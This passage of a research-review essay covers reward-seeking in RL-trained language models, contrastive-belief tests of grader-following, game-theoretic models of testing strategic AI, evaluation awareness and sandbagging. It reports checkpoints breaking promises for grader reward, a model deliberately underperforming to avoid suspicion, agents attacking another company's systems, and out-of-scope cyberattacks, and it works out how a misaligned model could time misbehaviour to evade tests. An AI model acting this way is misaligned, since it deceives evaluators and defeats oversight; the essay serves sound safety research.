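Animal breeding has the same limitation, since a breeder can select only for traits that already vary. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives a relation between a behaviour's covariance with reward and how the behaviour first changes in training. It compares this relation with the equation geneticists use for the response to selection, and uses it to explain why training tends to lengthen a model's answers at first and why different prompts and length budgets can reverse the trend.

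Training and contracts also differ in what happens when the rewards stop. The manager in the two-period career model stops working once nobody will judge her again. An AI model that has merely acquired a habit will keep it, because the habit is in its weights. OpenAI reports that RL on realistic scenarios, designed to encourage beneficial traits, improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover. This looks like a lasting change in disposition, but a model that had learned to work out what graders want would also score well on those benchmarks.

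### Does a model pursue its reward?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner argued that we should not expect a trained system to want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations need not involve any idea of reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats one of Turner's examples, a routine that grabs a piece of trash whenever trash appears near the centre of the system's view. Rewarding trash collection could produce this routine, even though the routine responds only to trash and involves no idea of reward.

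A system may not learn the goal its developers rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

Turner's argument shows that models don't automatically pursue reward, but it leaves open whether training can produce one that does. *Physics of RL*, an essay that sets out a simple mathematical model of training, points out that reasoning about the grader earns a high score on any task if the model is capable enough, it can infer what the grader rewards, and training doesn't penalise long reasoning. If a model sometimes reasons this way and scores better when it does, training will make such reasoning more common. The essay acknowledges that a model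 could instead reach the same scores through habits or, in the extreme case, by memorising a good action for every training task.

Such a model might track something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of motives, each aimed at something closely tied to which behaviour training will reinforce. One model might pursue its total reward on the current task, while another might pursue the credit that training assigns to a single action. These motives usually lead to the same behaviour in training, and according to the essay, there is no special reason to expect a model to pursue total reward in particular.

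A commenter on *Physics of RL* adds that it is easy to confuse whether a system plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it could change. Most agents in the economic models plan ahead but take the evaluator's rule as given, so those models don't describe an AI model that tampers with its own grader.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developer intends will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so watching them work cannot tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore define reward-seeking by how a model would behave if its beliefs about the grader were different, and they test for it by changing those beliefs.

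Researchers continue training the model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbook passages that present a claim as true, until it behaves as if it believes the claim. Stating the claim in the prompt would be easier but would fail for two reasons. Many of the claims are implausible, for instance that OpenAI's leadership insists on one style of programming loop, and a capable model would probably disbelieve them. It might also recognise a stated grader preference as a test. In one transcript, a model appeared loyal to users but had concluded that it should side with them because graders would reward that choice.

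A single belief is not enough either. Suppose the documents say that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact alternative to for-loops in the Python programming language, and the model starts to use more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may simply have brought comprehensions to the fore. The researchers therefore train two copies. The first copy's documents say that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, while the second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

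grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in copy 1) − (rate of comprehensions in copy 2).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would still be 40 points if reading about comprehensions had made both copies use them 10 points more often. A model that followed users instead of the grader would have a negative gap.

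To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to flatter users, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the largest gap for each version favoured the party it was trained to flatter.

### What the checkpoints did

The main experiment uses checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. They come from a run that improved the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released. On coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and a fictional European regulation, the gap between them stayed small and changed comparatively little. The growth was therefore specific to the grader rather than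 a sign of a general readiness to follow authorities.

The team then tested whether the model keeps its promises, which matters more than programming style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the job without it. One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

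| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure rests on about 300 attempts, so chance cannot explain the late gap. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing did not make it less honest, but the opposite belief made it far more honest. In the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they contained so much about honesty and promises. Measuring the gap between the two sets, rather than the change from the starting rate, removes this shared effect. A second task, in which the model suffers unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

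The late checkpoint's honesty depended on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded, much as a salesman's attention to customers may depend on whether it counts towards his bonus. A developer who saw the model keep its promise 91% of the time would have learned mostly what the model believed the grader would reward.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests. This version's average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a version of another open model, Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that it had adopted cheating less fully. Cheating still differs from reward-seeking. A model can learn the narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without representing the grader, and a reward-seeking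 model will behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

The models' written reasoning provides separate evidence. When one late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number and also given stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, it reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and returned 4. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Some of those actions must therefore have occurred without any written mention of a grader, so a developer who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed them.

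Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, quoted by Højmark and colleagues, describes a case that matches the economic models even more closely. A model that had obtained the correct answers without authorisation deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is how an agent would reason if it expected its audience to draw inferences from its results. This single case doesn't show how often models reason this way.

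### How far the result reaches

The o3 trend varied in strength between the coding evaluations, and the comparison on promises uses two checkpoints from one run, which lacked the safety training a released model would have had. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL. The effect did not appear. This counts against the idea that any RL on tasks with checkable answers makes a model seek reward, but it does not refute the o3 result, because Olmo 3 went through a different training run.

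The measure also assumes that the documents persuade the model equally well about the grader and about the other party. A late checkpoint with more experience of graders might believe claims about them more readily, and its gap would then grow even if it gave the grader no more weight than before. The flat results for other pairs of authorities don't rule this out, because those pairs don't include the grader.

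The method may also become less accurate if developers rely on it. A LessWrong reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether it works partly because no developer yet uses such a measurement in training, so models have had no reason to become suspicious of documents. A developer who rewarded small grader gaps would create the same problem as a search engine that relies heavily on data site owners can game.

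It is also unclear how much harder a model is to correct when it seeks reward. The worst case is a model that pleases graders now to achieve something else later, because further training might change its beliefs about graders but not its aims. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists this as an open question and suggests that current models more probably seek reward for its own sake. There are also signs of longer-range reasoning in Apollo Research's October 2026 study, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*.

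### Why varied training may favour tracking the grader

The coin-collecting agent could rely on running right because its levels were all alike. A language model trains on thousands of different tasks, and a trick that works on one may be useless on the next. *Physics of RL* models the competition between such local skills and reasoning about the grader. On each task,

average reward = p × (reward when reasoning about the grader) + (1 − p) × (reward otherwise),

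where p is now how often the model reasons about the grader. Training changes all three quantities. It raises p if reasoning about the grader currently earns more, and it improves each way of working in proportion to how often the model uses it.

On a single task, reasoning about the grader can prevail over local skill if it earns more reward from the start and local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or if the two start equal and it improves faster. If reasoning about the grader is rare at first, local skill will often prevail instead, because it gets nearly all the practice.

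Training on more varied tasks shifts the balance from task-specific skills towards working out what a grader wants, if lessons about graders carry over between tasks and task-specific skills do not. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of practice equally between tasks. Practice on one task does not improve the skills specific to another, but it improves the skill of working out what the other task's grader wants half as much as direct practice would.

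| Number of tasks | Practice on each task | Effective practice per task, local skill | Effective practice per task, tracking the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 50.5 |

With one task, tracking the grader and learning a task-specific skill have the same opportunity to improve. With a hundred tasks, tracking the grader gets about 50 times as much effective practice as any task-specific skill. In the essay's simulations, the rarer grader-tracking is at the start, the more task variety it needs before it dominates, and the relation is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. A low starting rate therefore delays reward-seeking but doesn't prevent it, as long as the developer keeps adding new kinds of task.

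These conclusions depend on the essay's assumptions that each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task in one of these ways does not help with the other. Commenters objected that reasoning about the grader also takes effort, and that it may be of little use without the task-specific skill to act on it. One also noted that arithmetic transfers very well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

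That last objection can be taken further, because a general disposition to do what the user asked would carry over too. Variety favours general strategies over narrow ones, but does not by itself favour tracking the grader over following instructions. The difference in reward between those two depends on how often the grader is wrong. Suppose both succeed on every task where the grader rewards what the developer wants, but on 2% of tasks it rewards something else, and only the model that tracks the grader scores. Tracking then earns 0.02 more on average, so training pushes towards it. Repairing those graders would remove that pressure but create none in the other direction, since a reward-seeking model would still get full marks.

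Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes the selection account measurable. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and the team tested it on several training pipelines and models. Researchers could use such measurements to help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that variety in training tasks favours reward-seeking, for instance by training one copy of a model on a few kinds of task and another on many.

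*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* offers some evidence that training works by selection. It finds that the success rate of each of a model's reasoning patterns stays fairly stable during RL, while training changes how often the model uses each one. For example, if a model uses two patterns that succeed 40% and 80% of the time, raising the second pattern's share from 20% to 90% increases overall success from 48% to 76%, even though neither pattern has improved. An outside observer could easily mistake that increase for the result of greater effort.

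### Paying to protect a partner

The checkpoints in the o3 study worked alone. Schoen, one of the study's co-authors, notes that they had almost certainly not been trained with other agents, whereas newer models presumably have. Malenfant tested a separate question, how models treat each other when effort is costly, using the game in which one model can pay to look up a hazard that threatens its partner.

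In the most controlled version, the partner follows a script. If the model looks up the hazard, the pair succeeds, which is worth 1 in total, and the model receives a share α of that. Looking it up costs k and means giving up a local reward of 0.35. The model therefore gains

α − 0.35 − k

by making the effort, and a self-interested agent will do so only if its share exceeds 0.35 + k. With k = 0.10 the threshold is 0.45. At a share of 0.40, a look-up would leave the pair 0.55 better off but cost the model 0.05, which is the moral hazard problem in miniature.

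Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions per model. Three models switched close to the predicted threshold, with average errors of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often they looked up the hazard when doing so would lose them 0.05, make no difference, or gain them 0.05.

| Model | Loses 0.05 | No difference | Gains 0.05 |
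|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Two other models did not behave like the agent in the theory. Muse Spark 1.1 looked up the hazard more than half the time at every setting, although it did so more often when its share was larger. Claude Fable 5 looked it up in 97.9% of the cases where it stood to lose by doing so. Fable always identified the better-paid option correctly when Malenfant asked, so its choices were not mistakes in arithmetic. In some of its explanations, it acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

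Even Opus fits the theory less well than its small error suggests. It made a look-up in 46.3% of all the cases where doing so would lose it points, but in only 15% of those just below the threshold at which a look-up starts to gain it points. It must therefore have made look-ups more often further below the threshold, which no agent interested only in its own score would do.

The models behaved differently again in the complete game, where both partners choose what to do. If both look up hazards, each gets 0.65 − k, where k is the cost of looking them up. A model that keeps the local reward while its partner looks up hazards gets 0.50, so a self-interested model should stop looking them up once k exceeds 0.15. If neither looks them up, each gets only 0.35, so the pair does better by cooperating up to a k of 0.30. Sol still looked up the hazard 70% of the time when k was 0.30, but only 4.4%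 of the time when it was 0.40. It behaved more like a member of a team with a common score than like a free-rider. Fable, which had been generous with a scripted partner, looked up the hazard in just 5.6% of cases when k was 0.15. A model's willingness to work for others evidently varies with the setting, so a measurement from one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

These experiments also test something narrower than the reward-seeking study does. The prompt lists the payoffs, and the points never change the model's weights, so a model that responds to the payoffs is following instructions about a game. The results show that several models can behave like the agent in the theory when the incentives are stated. They are weak evidence that the same models would shirk in ordinary work, where nobody states what a model loses by checking or who benefits.

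### What training changed in the game

Malenfant also trained open models on the game. The largest improvement came from having SmolLM3-3B, a small model, imitate scripted examples of the whole sequence, from looking up the hazard to acting on a warning. Its team success rose from 0.9% to 64.7%. RL alone barely changed the success rate. Before training, the model looked up hazards in only 4.7% of cases, so RL had little to reinforce, which fits the covariance formula. But this RL rewarded well-formed reasoning and the correct target actions, not the game's score, so the result does not show what the model would have learned from a reward for team success.

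Imitation could also increase a model's effort without making its team much more successful. Qwen3-0.6B's rate of looking up hazards rose from 0.4% to 74.5% of cases, but its team's success rate reached only 0.7% because the model rarely passed on what it found. An evaluator who counted only look-ups would have reported a large increase in cooperation.

Searching for better instructions, which changes the prompt but not the weights, had the opposite weakness. It led Muse to exploit a pattern that predicted which option was unsafe, but it did not affect every model the same way. The search produced three sets of instructions for Opus, and all three scored 100%. One had Opus look up the hazard every time, while the other two almost never did. When Malenfant changed the pattern, the set that had Opus look up the hazard every time still scored 100%, but the other two scored far lower.

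Malenfant's remedy, called CREDIT, changes what the search rewards. It presents groups of cases that look identical but have different hidden hazards, so no rule based on appearance can solve them all. It replays each case with and without the look-up, and gives credit only if the look-up improved the score in every version, even after the deduction for using it. This measure is harder to game than a count of look-ups and more informative about effort than the team's score. Instructions found this way kept the models looking up hazards when the pattern changed. Muse and Opus then completed the whole sequence almost perfectly, while the three smaller open models still often failed to use the warnings they received.

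## When does a test show how an AI system will behave afterwards?

Malenfant could check whether a model still behaved well after the game changed, but a developer about to release a model has to predict how it will behave after a larger change, from tests to ordinary use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) study this problem as a game between a company and an AI coding assistant in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*.

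The assistant is either aligned and writes secure code, or misaligned and would rather put security holes into the code that customers use. The company considers the two equally likely. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no security holes. Customers then use the assistant 10,000 times.

### A habit, or a strategy

Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks, whether or not they are tests. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. An aligned model always passes. If the model was equally likely to be aligned or misaligned before testing, a clean pass lowers the odds of misalignment to about 1 in 23,000. Rarer misbehavior is harder to catch. At a rate of 0.1%, a misaligned model passes all 1,000 tests 37% of the time, and a clean pass still leaves a 27% chance that the model is misaligned.

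Now suppose that the misaligned model acts strategically, cares only about what happens after release, and always knows whether it is in a test. It behaves well in all 1,000 tests and misbehaves in all 10,000 uses, much as Volkswagen's cars did. Since both kinds of model pass every test, the chance of misalignment stays at 50% however many tests the company runs.

Kovařík and colleagues point out that such tests still put a lower limit on ability, because a model that solves a problem must be able to solve it. Failure doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, since it may have held back.

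### When the model cannot tell

Suppose instead that the tests look exactly like real use and the model remembers nothing from one task to the next. It then has to choose a single rate of misbehaviour, p, for both. Let each security hole in real use be worth 1 to it, and let writing secure code be worth nothing, the same as not being released. The model maximises its chance of passing times the number of holes it can then create:

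(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p.

A small increase in p raises the second factor by a fraction proportional to 1/p and lowers the first by a fraction proportional to 1,000/(1 − p). The two effects balance at the best rate, so 1 − p = 1,000p, which gives p = 1/1,001.

| Rate of misbehaviour | Chance of passing | Security holes after release | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
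| 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

The tests therefore catch 63% of misaligned models and restrain the rest, which create ten security holes instead of 10,000. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) calls these effects screening and discipline.

The strategic model passes as often as the one with a fixed 0.1% habit, but more testing affects them differently. Running 10,000 tests would almost certainly expose the fixed habit. The strategic model would lower its rate to about 1 in 10,000, still pass 37% of the time, and create one security hole.

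### What the result assumes

These figures depend on the model gaining nothing from good behaviour. If secure code were worth more to it than 1/1,001 of a security hole, its best rate would be zero, because it would lose all the value of being in use if it failed a test. It would pass every test and then go on behaving well, so the company would have a harmless product but would have learned nothing about the model's aims.

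Memory matters even more. A model that remembered whether it had finished its 1,000 tests could behave well during them and misbehave in every later use, gaining 10,000 instead of 3.7. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) shows that in general there is no limit to how much a player can gain from memory.

The model's goals also have to stay the same after the tests. If further training changed them, the pass would be evidence only about the earlier model.

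Finally, a single failure has to stop the release. If the company excused one failure as an honest mistake, a strategic model would raise its rate to about 1.6 in 1,000, pass 52% of the time and create 16 security holes. But the company would have good reason to excuse one, because an aligned model that makes one honest mistake in 1,000 tasks would fail the strict rule 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues find that testing can still screen out misaligned models when the evaluator cannot commit to a rule, but only if the model is unsure whether it is in a test.

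### Occasional clues

Real models probably fall between these extremes, with most tasks giving no clue about whether they are tests and a few making it clear. It matters a lot whether the clues appear in tests or in real use.

Suppose 5% of real uses contain a clue that they are not tests, because the clue could never occur in a test. A misaligned model can misbehave only when it sees such a clue. It then passes every test and creates 500 security holes. More tests make no difference, because the model never misbehaves in a task that might be a test. In this example, waiting for a clue is the model's best strategy as long as clues appear in at least 1 in 1,001 uses.

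Now suppose the clues appear only in tests, and the model recognises 90% of the tests. A task without a clue might be real or one of the 100 tests the model cannot recognise, so it acts as if there were only 100 tests. It misbehaves in about 1% of tasks without a clue, passes 37% of the time and creates 100 security holes. More tests do help here, because the model will also fail to recognise some of the new ones. With 10,000 tests, the number of holes falls to ten.

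When clues are rarer in real use, running more tests can restrain a misaligned model but also make it harder to catch. If the clue appears in 1 in 2,000 uses, a misaligned model passes 1,000 tests 61% of the time and creates ten security holes. With 2,000 tests, its best strategy is to wait for the clue, so it always passes and creates only five holes. A higher pass rate would therefore not show that fewer models were misaligned.

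### Misconduct that nobody recognises

The example so far assumes that the company recognises every security hole it sees. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, which they call pretending, where the model takes a harmful action that the evaluator cannot tell apart from good work. Pretending is worth less to the model than open misbehaviour but carries no risk of detection.

In the calculation, pretending replaces good behaviour. If pretending is worth more than 1/1,001 of an open security hole, the model pretends every time and passes every test. If it is worth 0.01, the model would gain 100 from 10,000 uses, compared with 3.7 from occasional open misbehaviour. More tests would only strengthen the model's preference for harm that nobody notices, so the evaluator has to get better at recognising harm.

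### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell evaluation from deployment. It traces the first anecdote to 2024, when Claude 3 Opus suggested during a task that someone might have planted an odd passage to see whether it was paying attention. It also cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Given one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, the best of nine models would correctly identify the test 83% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When the transcripts showed a model acting as an agent, the figure was 95%.

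Models' internal activity also contains information about whether a prompt is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read this activity could rank test prompts above ordinary ones more than 70% of the time in all six models studied. This doesn't show that the models act on the distinction. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

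Some evaluators now doubt their own results because the system may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Apollo Research's tests of Astra for deception and sabotage. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

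Counting such mentions can understate awareness, since Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 found that the model did not always voice it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports voiced awareness in line with earlier models, based on about 4,100 audit investigations. Anthropic also examines its models' internals, and a judge scores how far an internal belief about a test shaped the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that, by this measure, awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

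### Does awareness change behaviour?

One way to find out whether a test predicts later behaviour is to keep the task the same and change what the model believes about it. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a honeypot, a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This result is tentative, because the experiment took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single environment. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of honeypots, yet seemed to exploit ordinary weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did, so a developer who looked only at the honeypots would have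 overrated Fable 5.2's honesty.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models, acting as agents, handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a wrong one lowered the rate. The gap between tests and real situations was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test measured.

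The two results are compatible. Peralice's sentence told the model that behaviour was being measured, which is close to stating the objective. A model that knows it is in a test but thinks the test measures persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in real work. This cannot happen in the game, because the model there always knows what the evaluator wants.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model careless. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The test would exaggerate the danger if Astra attacked only when the environment really was simulated. However, models from other developers have wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were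 simulated before acting outside their scope.

Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signals related to testing and monitoring. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that doing so made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The model still misbehaved less than two unmodified earlier models. This method is more informative than counting the remarks in which a model suspects a test, because it estimates an effect on behaviour, but it may also disturb other things in the model.

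### Holding back on purpose

A model that recognises a test might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that if regulations depend on what a model can do in a test, a model that sandbags will look less dangerous than it is.

Kovařík and colleagues describe an early example. Claude 3.7 had read that a score above 50% on biology questions would prevent its deployment, and it planned to get some answers wrong. It then reasoned that the real test might be whether it would deliberately answer wrongly, and submitted correct answers. It behaved honestly in the end, but partly because of what it thought the evaluator wanted.

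Clinicians who suspect patients of exaggerating a memory problem use multiple-choice tests. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand attempts, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this test on small language models told to underperform. The models did not systematically avoid the right answers, so the clinical check would have missed their underperformance.

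Other studies examine the model's reasoning. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts a question as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and a second model, after reading the whole transcript, judges that the error was deliberate. This avoids mistaking a lack of knowledge for sandbagging, but it works only when the reasoning reveals the intention. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

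That experiment shows what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. This is somewhat reassuring, but, as OpenAI acknowledges, it is hard to tell from a model's actions alone whether it is holding back or lacks the ability.

### Would realistic tests or interpretability be enough?

Some people expect that developers will always be able to make tests that models can't tell from real use. OpenAI made a good attempt when it simulated Astra's deployment. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation unchanged, and had Astra produce the next turn while another model simulated the tools' responses. A judge that compared each simulated run with the original mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

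Astra still mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, 34 against 73. It also had about 57% fewer flags than Sol on tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so voiced awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement.

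The game suggests that a recognition rate of 9.6% in tests would not be disastrous in itself, since it would waste only about a tenth of them. The greater danger is a clue that appears only in real use, and none of these figures measures how often a model can be certain that a task is real. It is also unclear whether tests will become easier or harder to recognise as AI improves. Kovařík and colleagues note that more capable AI will help evaluators build realistic tests but will also be better at spotting them.

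Others put their hopes in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Misleading a tool that reads its internal activity may be harder for a model than doing well on a standard benchmark. But so far, the classifiers used for this vary between models and transfer poorly from one kind of deception to another, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Training models to satisfy the tool could also backfire, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning did. Kovařík and colleagues regard both hopes as predictions about future methods, which researchers can settle only by building and trying those methods. They take much the same view of critics' claim that testing will inevitably fail for very capable systems and merely create false confidence.

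A company can rely less on the test if it also monitors the model in real use. In the game, a model that recognises real use misbehaves 10,000 times because nobody is monitoring it by then. If monitors catch half of all misbehaviour and the company withdraws the model at the first detection, the model will misbehave only twice on average. Such monitoring does not help when a single act could do irreversible harm.

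### Should evaluators announce the chance of detection?

In the audit example where lying gains 10 and carries a fine of 40, honesty pays if the evaluator catches at least 20% of lies. An evaluator who catches 30% should disclose that rate if agents believe it is lower, but disclosing a rate of 10% would only show agents that lying pays.

An evaluator can deter more cheating by announcing only its average detection rate. Suppose it catches 35% of cheating on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half. Agents who know only the average of 22.5% do better by being honest on every task. If they know the rate for each task, they will cheat on the half where it is 10%. Announcing the average works for the same reason as pooling results in a rating, and it also requires agents to believe the announcement.

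But an agent that expects a check may try to interfere with it. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI coordinated on an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They could already get correct answers by cheating, but believed that the grader would check how they had obtained them. The grader did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models their decision and concludes that an agent attacks only if it considers a check sufficiently likely, and that this threshold is higher when attacking seems more dangerous. In this model, announcing a check could therefore make behaviour worse.

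The gain from attacking also depends on whether the agents can reach the record the evaluator will check, so an evaluator who keeps it out of reach can announce a check without giving them this motive to attack. Graber's conclusion rests on one incident, and his model describes the hundreds of agents that joined the attack rather than the few that made it possible.

Developers can announce how likely detection is without publishing how it works. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests that developers remove details of specific tests and oversight methods from the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam thinks this is feasible and would make reasoning about graders less useful to a model, but the arguments are mostly conceptual, and experiments are still under way.

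The evidence that announcements deter models is mixed. Ozer and Nti's notice about a human auditor had no clear effect on cheating, whereas peralice's single sentence had a large effect on Fable 5.2. If a developer gives such a notice only during tests, the model can use it to work out when to behave. Good behaviour under the notice could be evidence of how the model will act after release only if the notice also appeared in ordinary use and was backed by real monitoring.

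## What do benchmark scores lead AI developers to work on?

Customers, investors and regulators compare AI developers by their models' scores on public benchmarks, so developers have a reason to work on whatever raises those scores. A benchmark is a standard set of test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks. Its designer decides which items to include and how much each one counts. Most designers average the scores on all the items, so a question about a trivial skill counts as much as one about an important skill.

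### How much each item should count

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) works out better weights for benchmark items by adapting Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several tasks. In the model, the benchmark's designer publishes a weight for each item, and a developer then invests in raising its weighted score.

Take a benchmark with a single item of weight v. The developer improves its performance on the item by mv, where m measures how easy the item is to improve, and spends mv²/2 on doing so. The score also depends on luck, for instance in how a training run turns out. If this luck has variance s and r measures the developer's dislike of risk, the risk costs the developer rsv²/2. A designer who values each unit of performance at w, and also counts the developer's costs, maximises

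wmv − mv²/2 − rsv²/2,

so the best weight is

v = wm / (m + rs).

When w and m are both 1, this equals 1/(1 + rσ²), the best share in a simple contract. An item that is noisy or hard to improve should count for less than its value to society, because a high weight would expose the developer to a lot of risk for little improvement.

With many items, the formula becomes

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

Here v lists the items' weights and w lists their social values. M is a table of how easy the items are to improve, including how much working on one item helps or harms another. Σ is a similar table for noise, and r is again the developer's dislike of risk.

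Suppose two items each have a social value of 1, their ease of improvement is 4 and 1, and work on one does not affect the other. If r times the noise is 1 for each, the best weights are 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. These weights create a surplus of 1.85, only slightly more than the 1.79 created by the best equal weights. If the easier item instead has no social value, the best weights are 0 and 0.5, and the surplus is 0.25. Equal weights then create at most 0.07, because the developer puts four-fifths of its spending into the item with no social value.

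It can be best to give a worthless item some weight. If work on the worthless item, which is the easier one, also improves the valuable item (an entry of 1 linking them in M), the best weights are 0.11 on the worthless item and 0.44 on the valuable one. If that work harms the valuable item (an entry of −1), the weight on the worthless item becomes −0.11 and the other stays at 0.44, so the designer should mark developers down for doing well on the worthless item.

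### An audit of existing test items

Haupt and colleagues then looked for weak items in OLMES, a widely used collection of multiple-choice tests. They measured social value by surveying 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. They then used a language model to match each test item to the work activities it most resembled. Weighted by closeness, 6% of the matches were to activities where workers welcomed AI in either role, and 27–29% were to activities where they wanted little or none of it. In a sample of 317 items, every mathematics item scored worse on both measures than at least one general-knowledge item.

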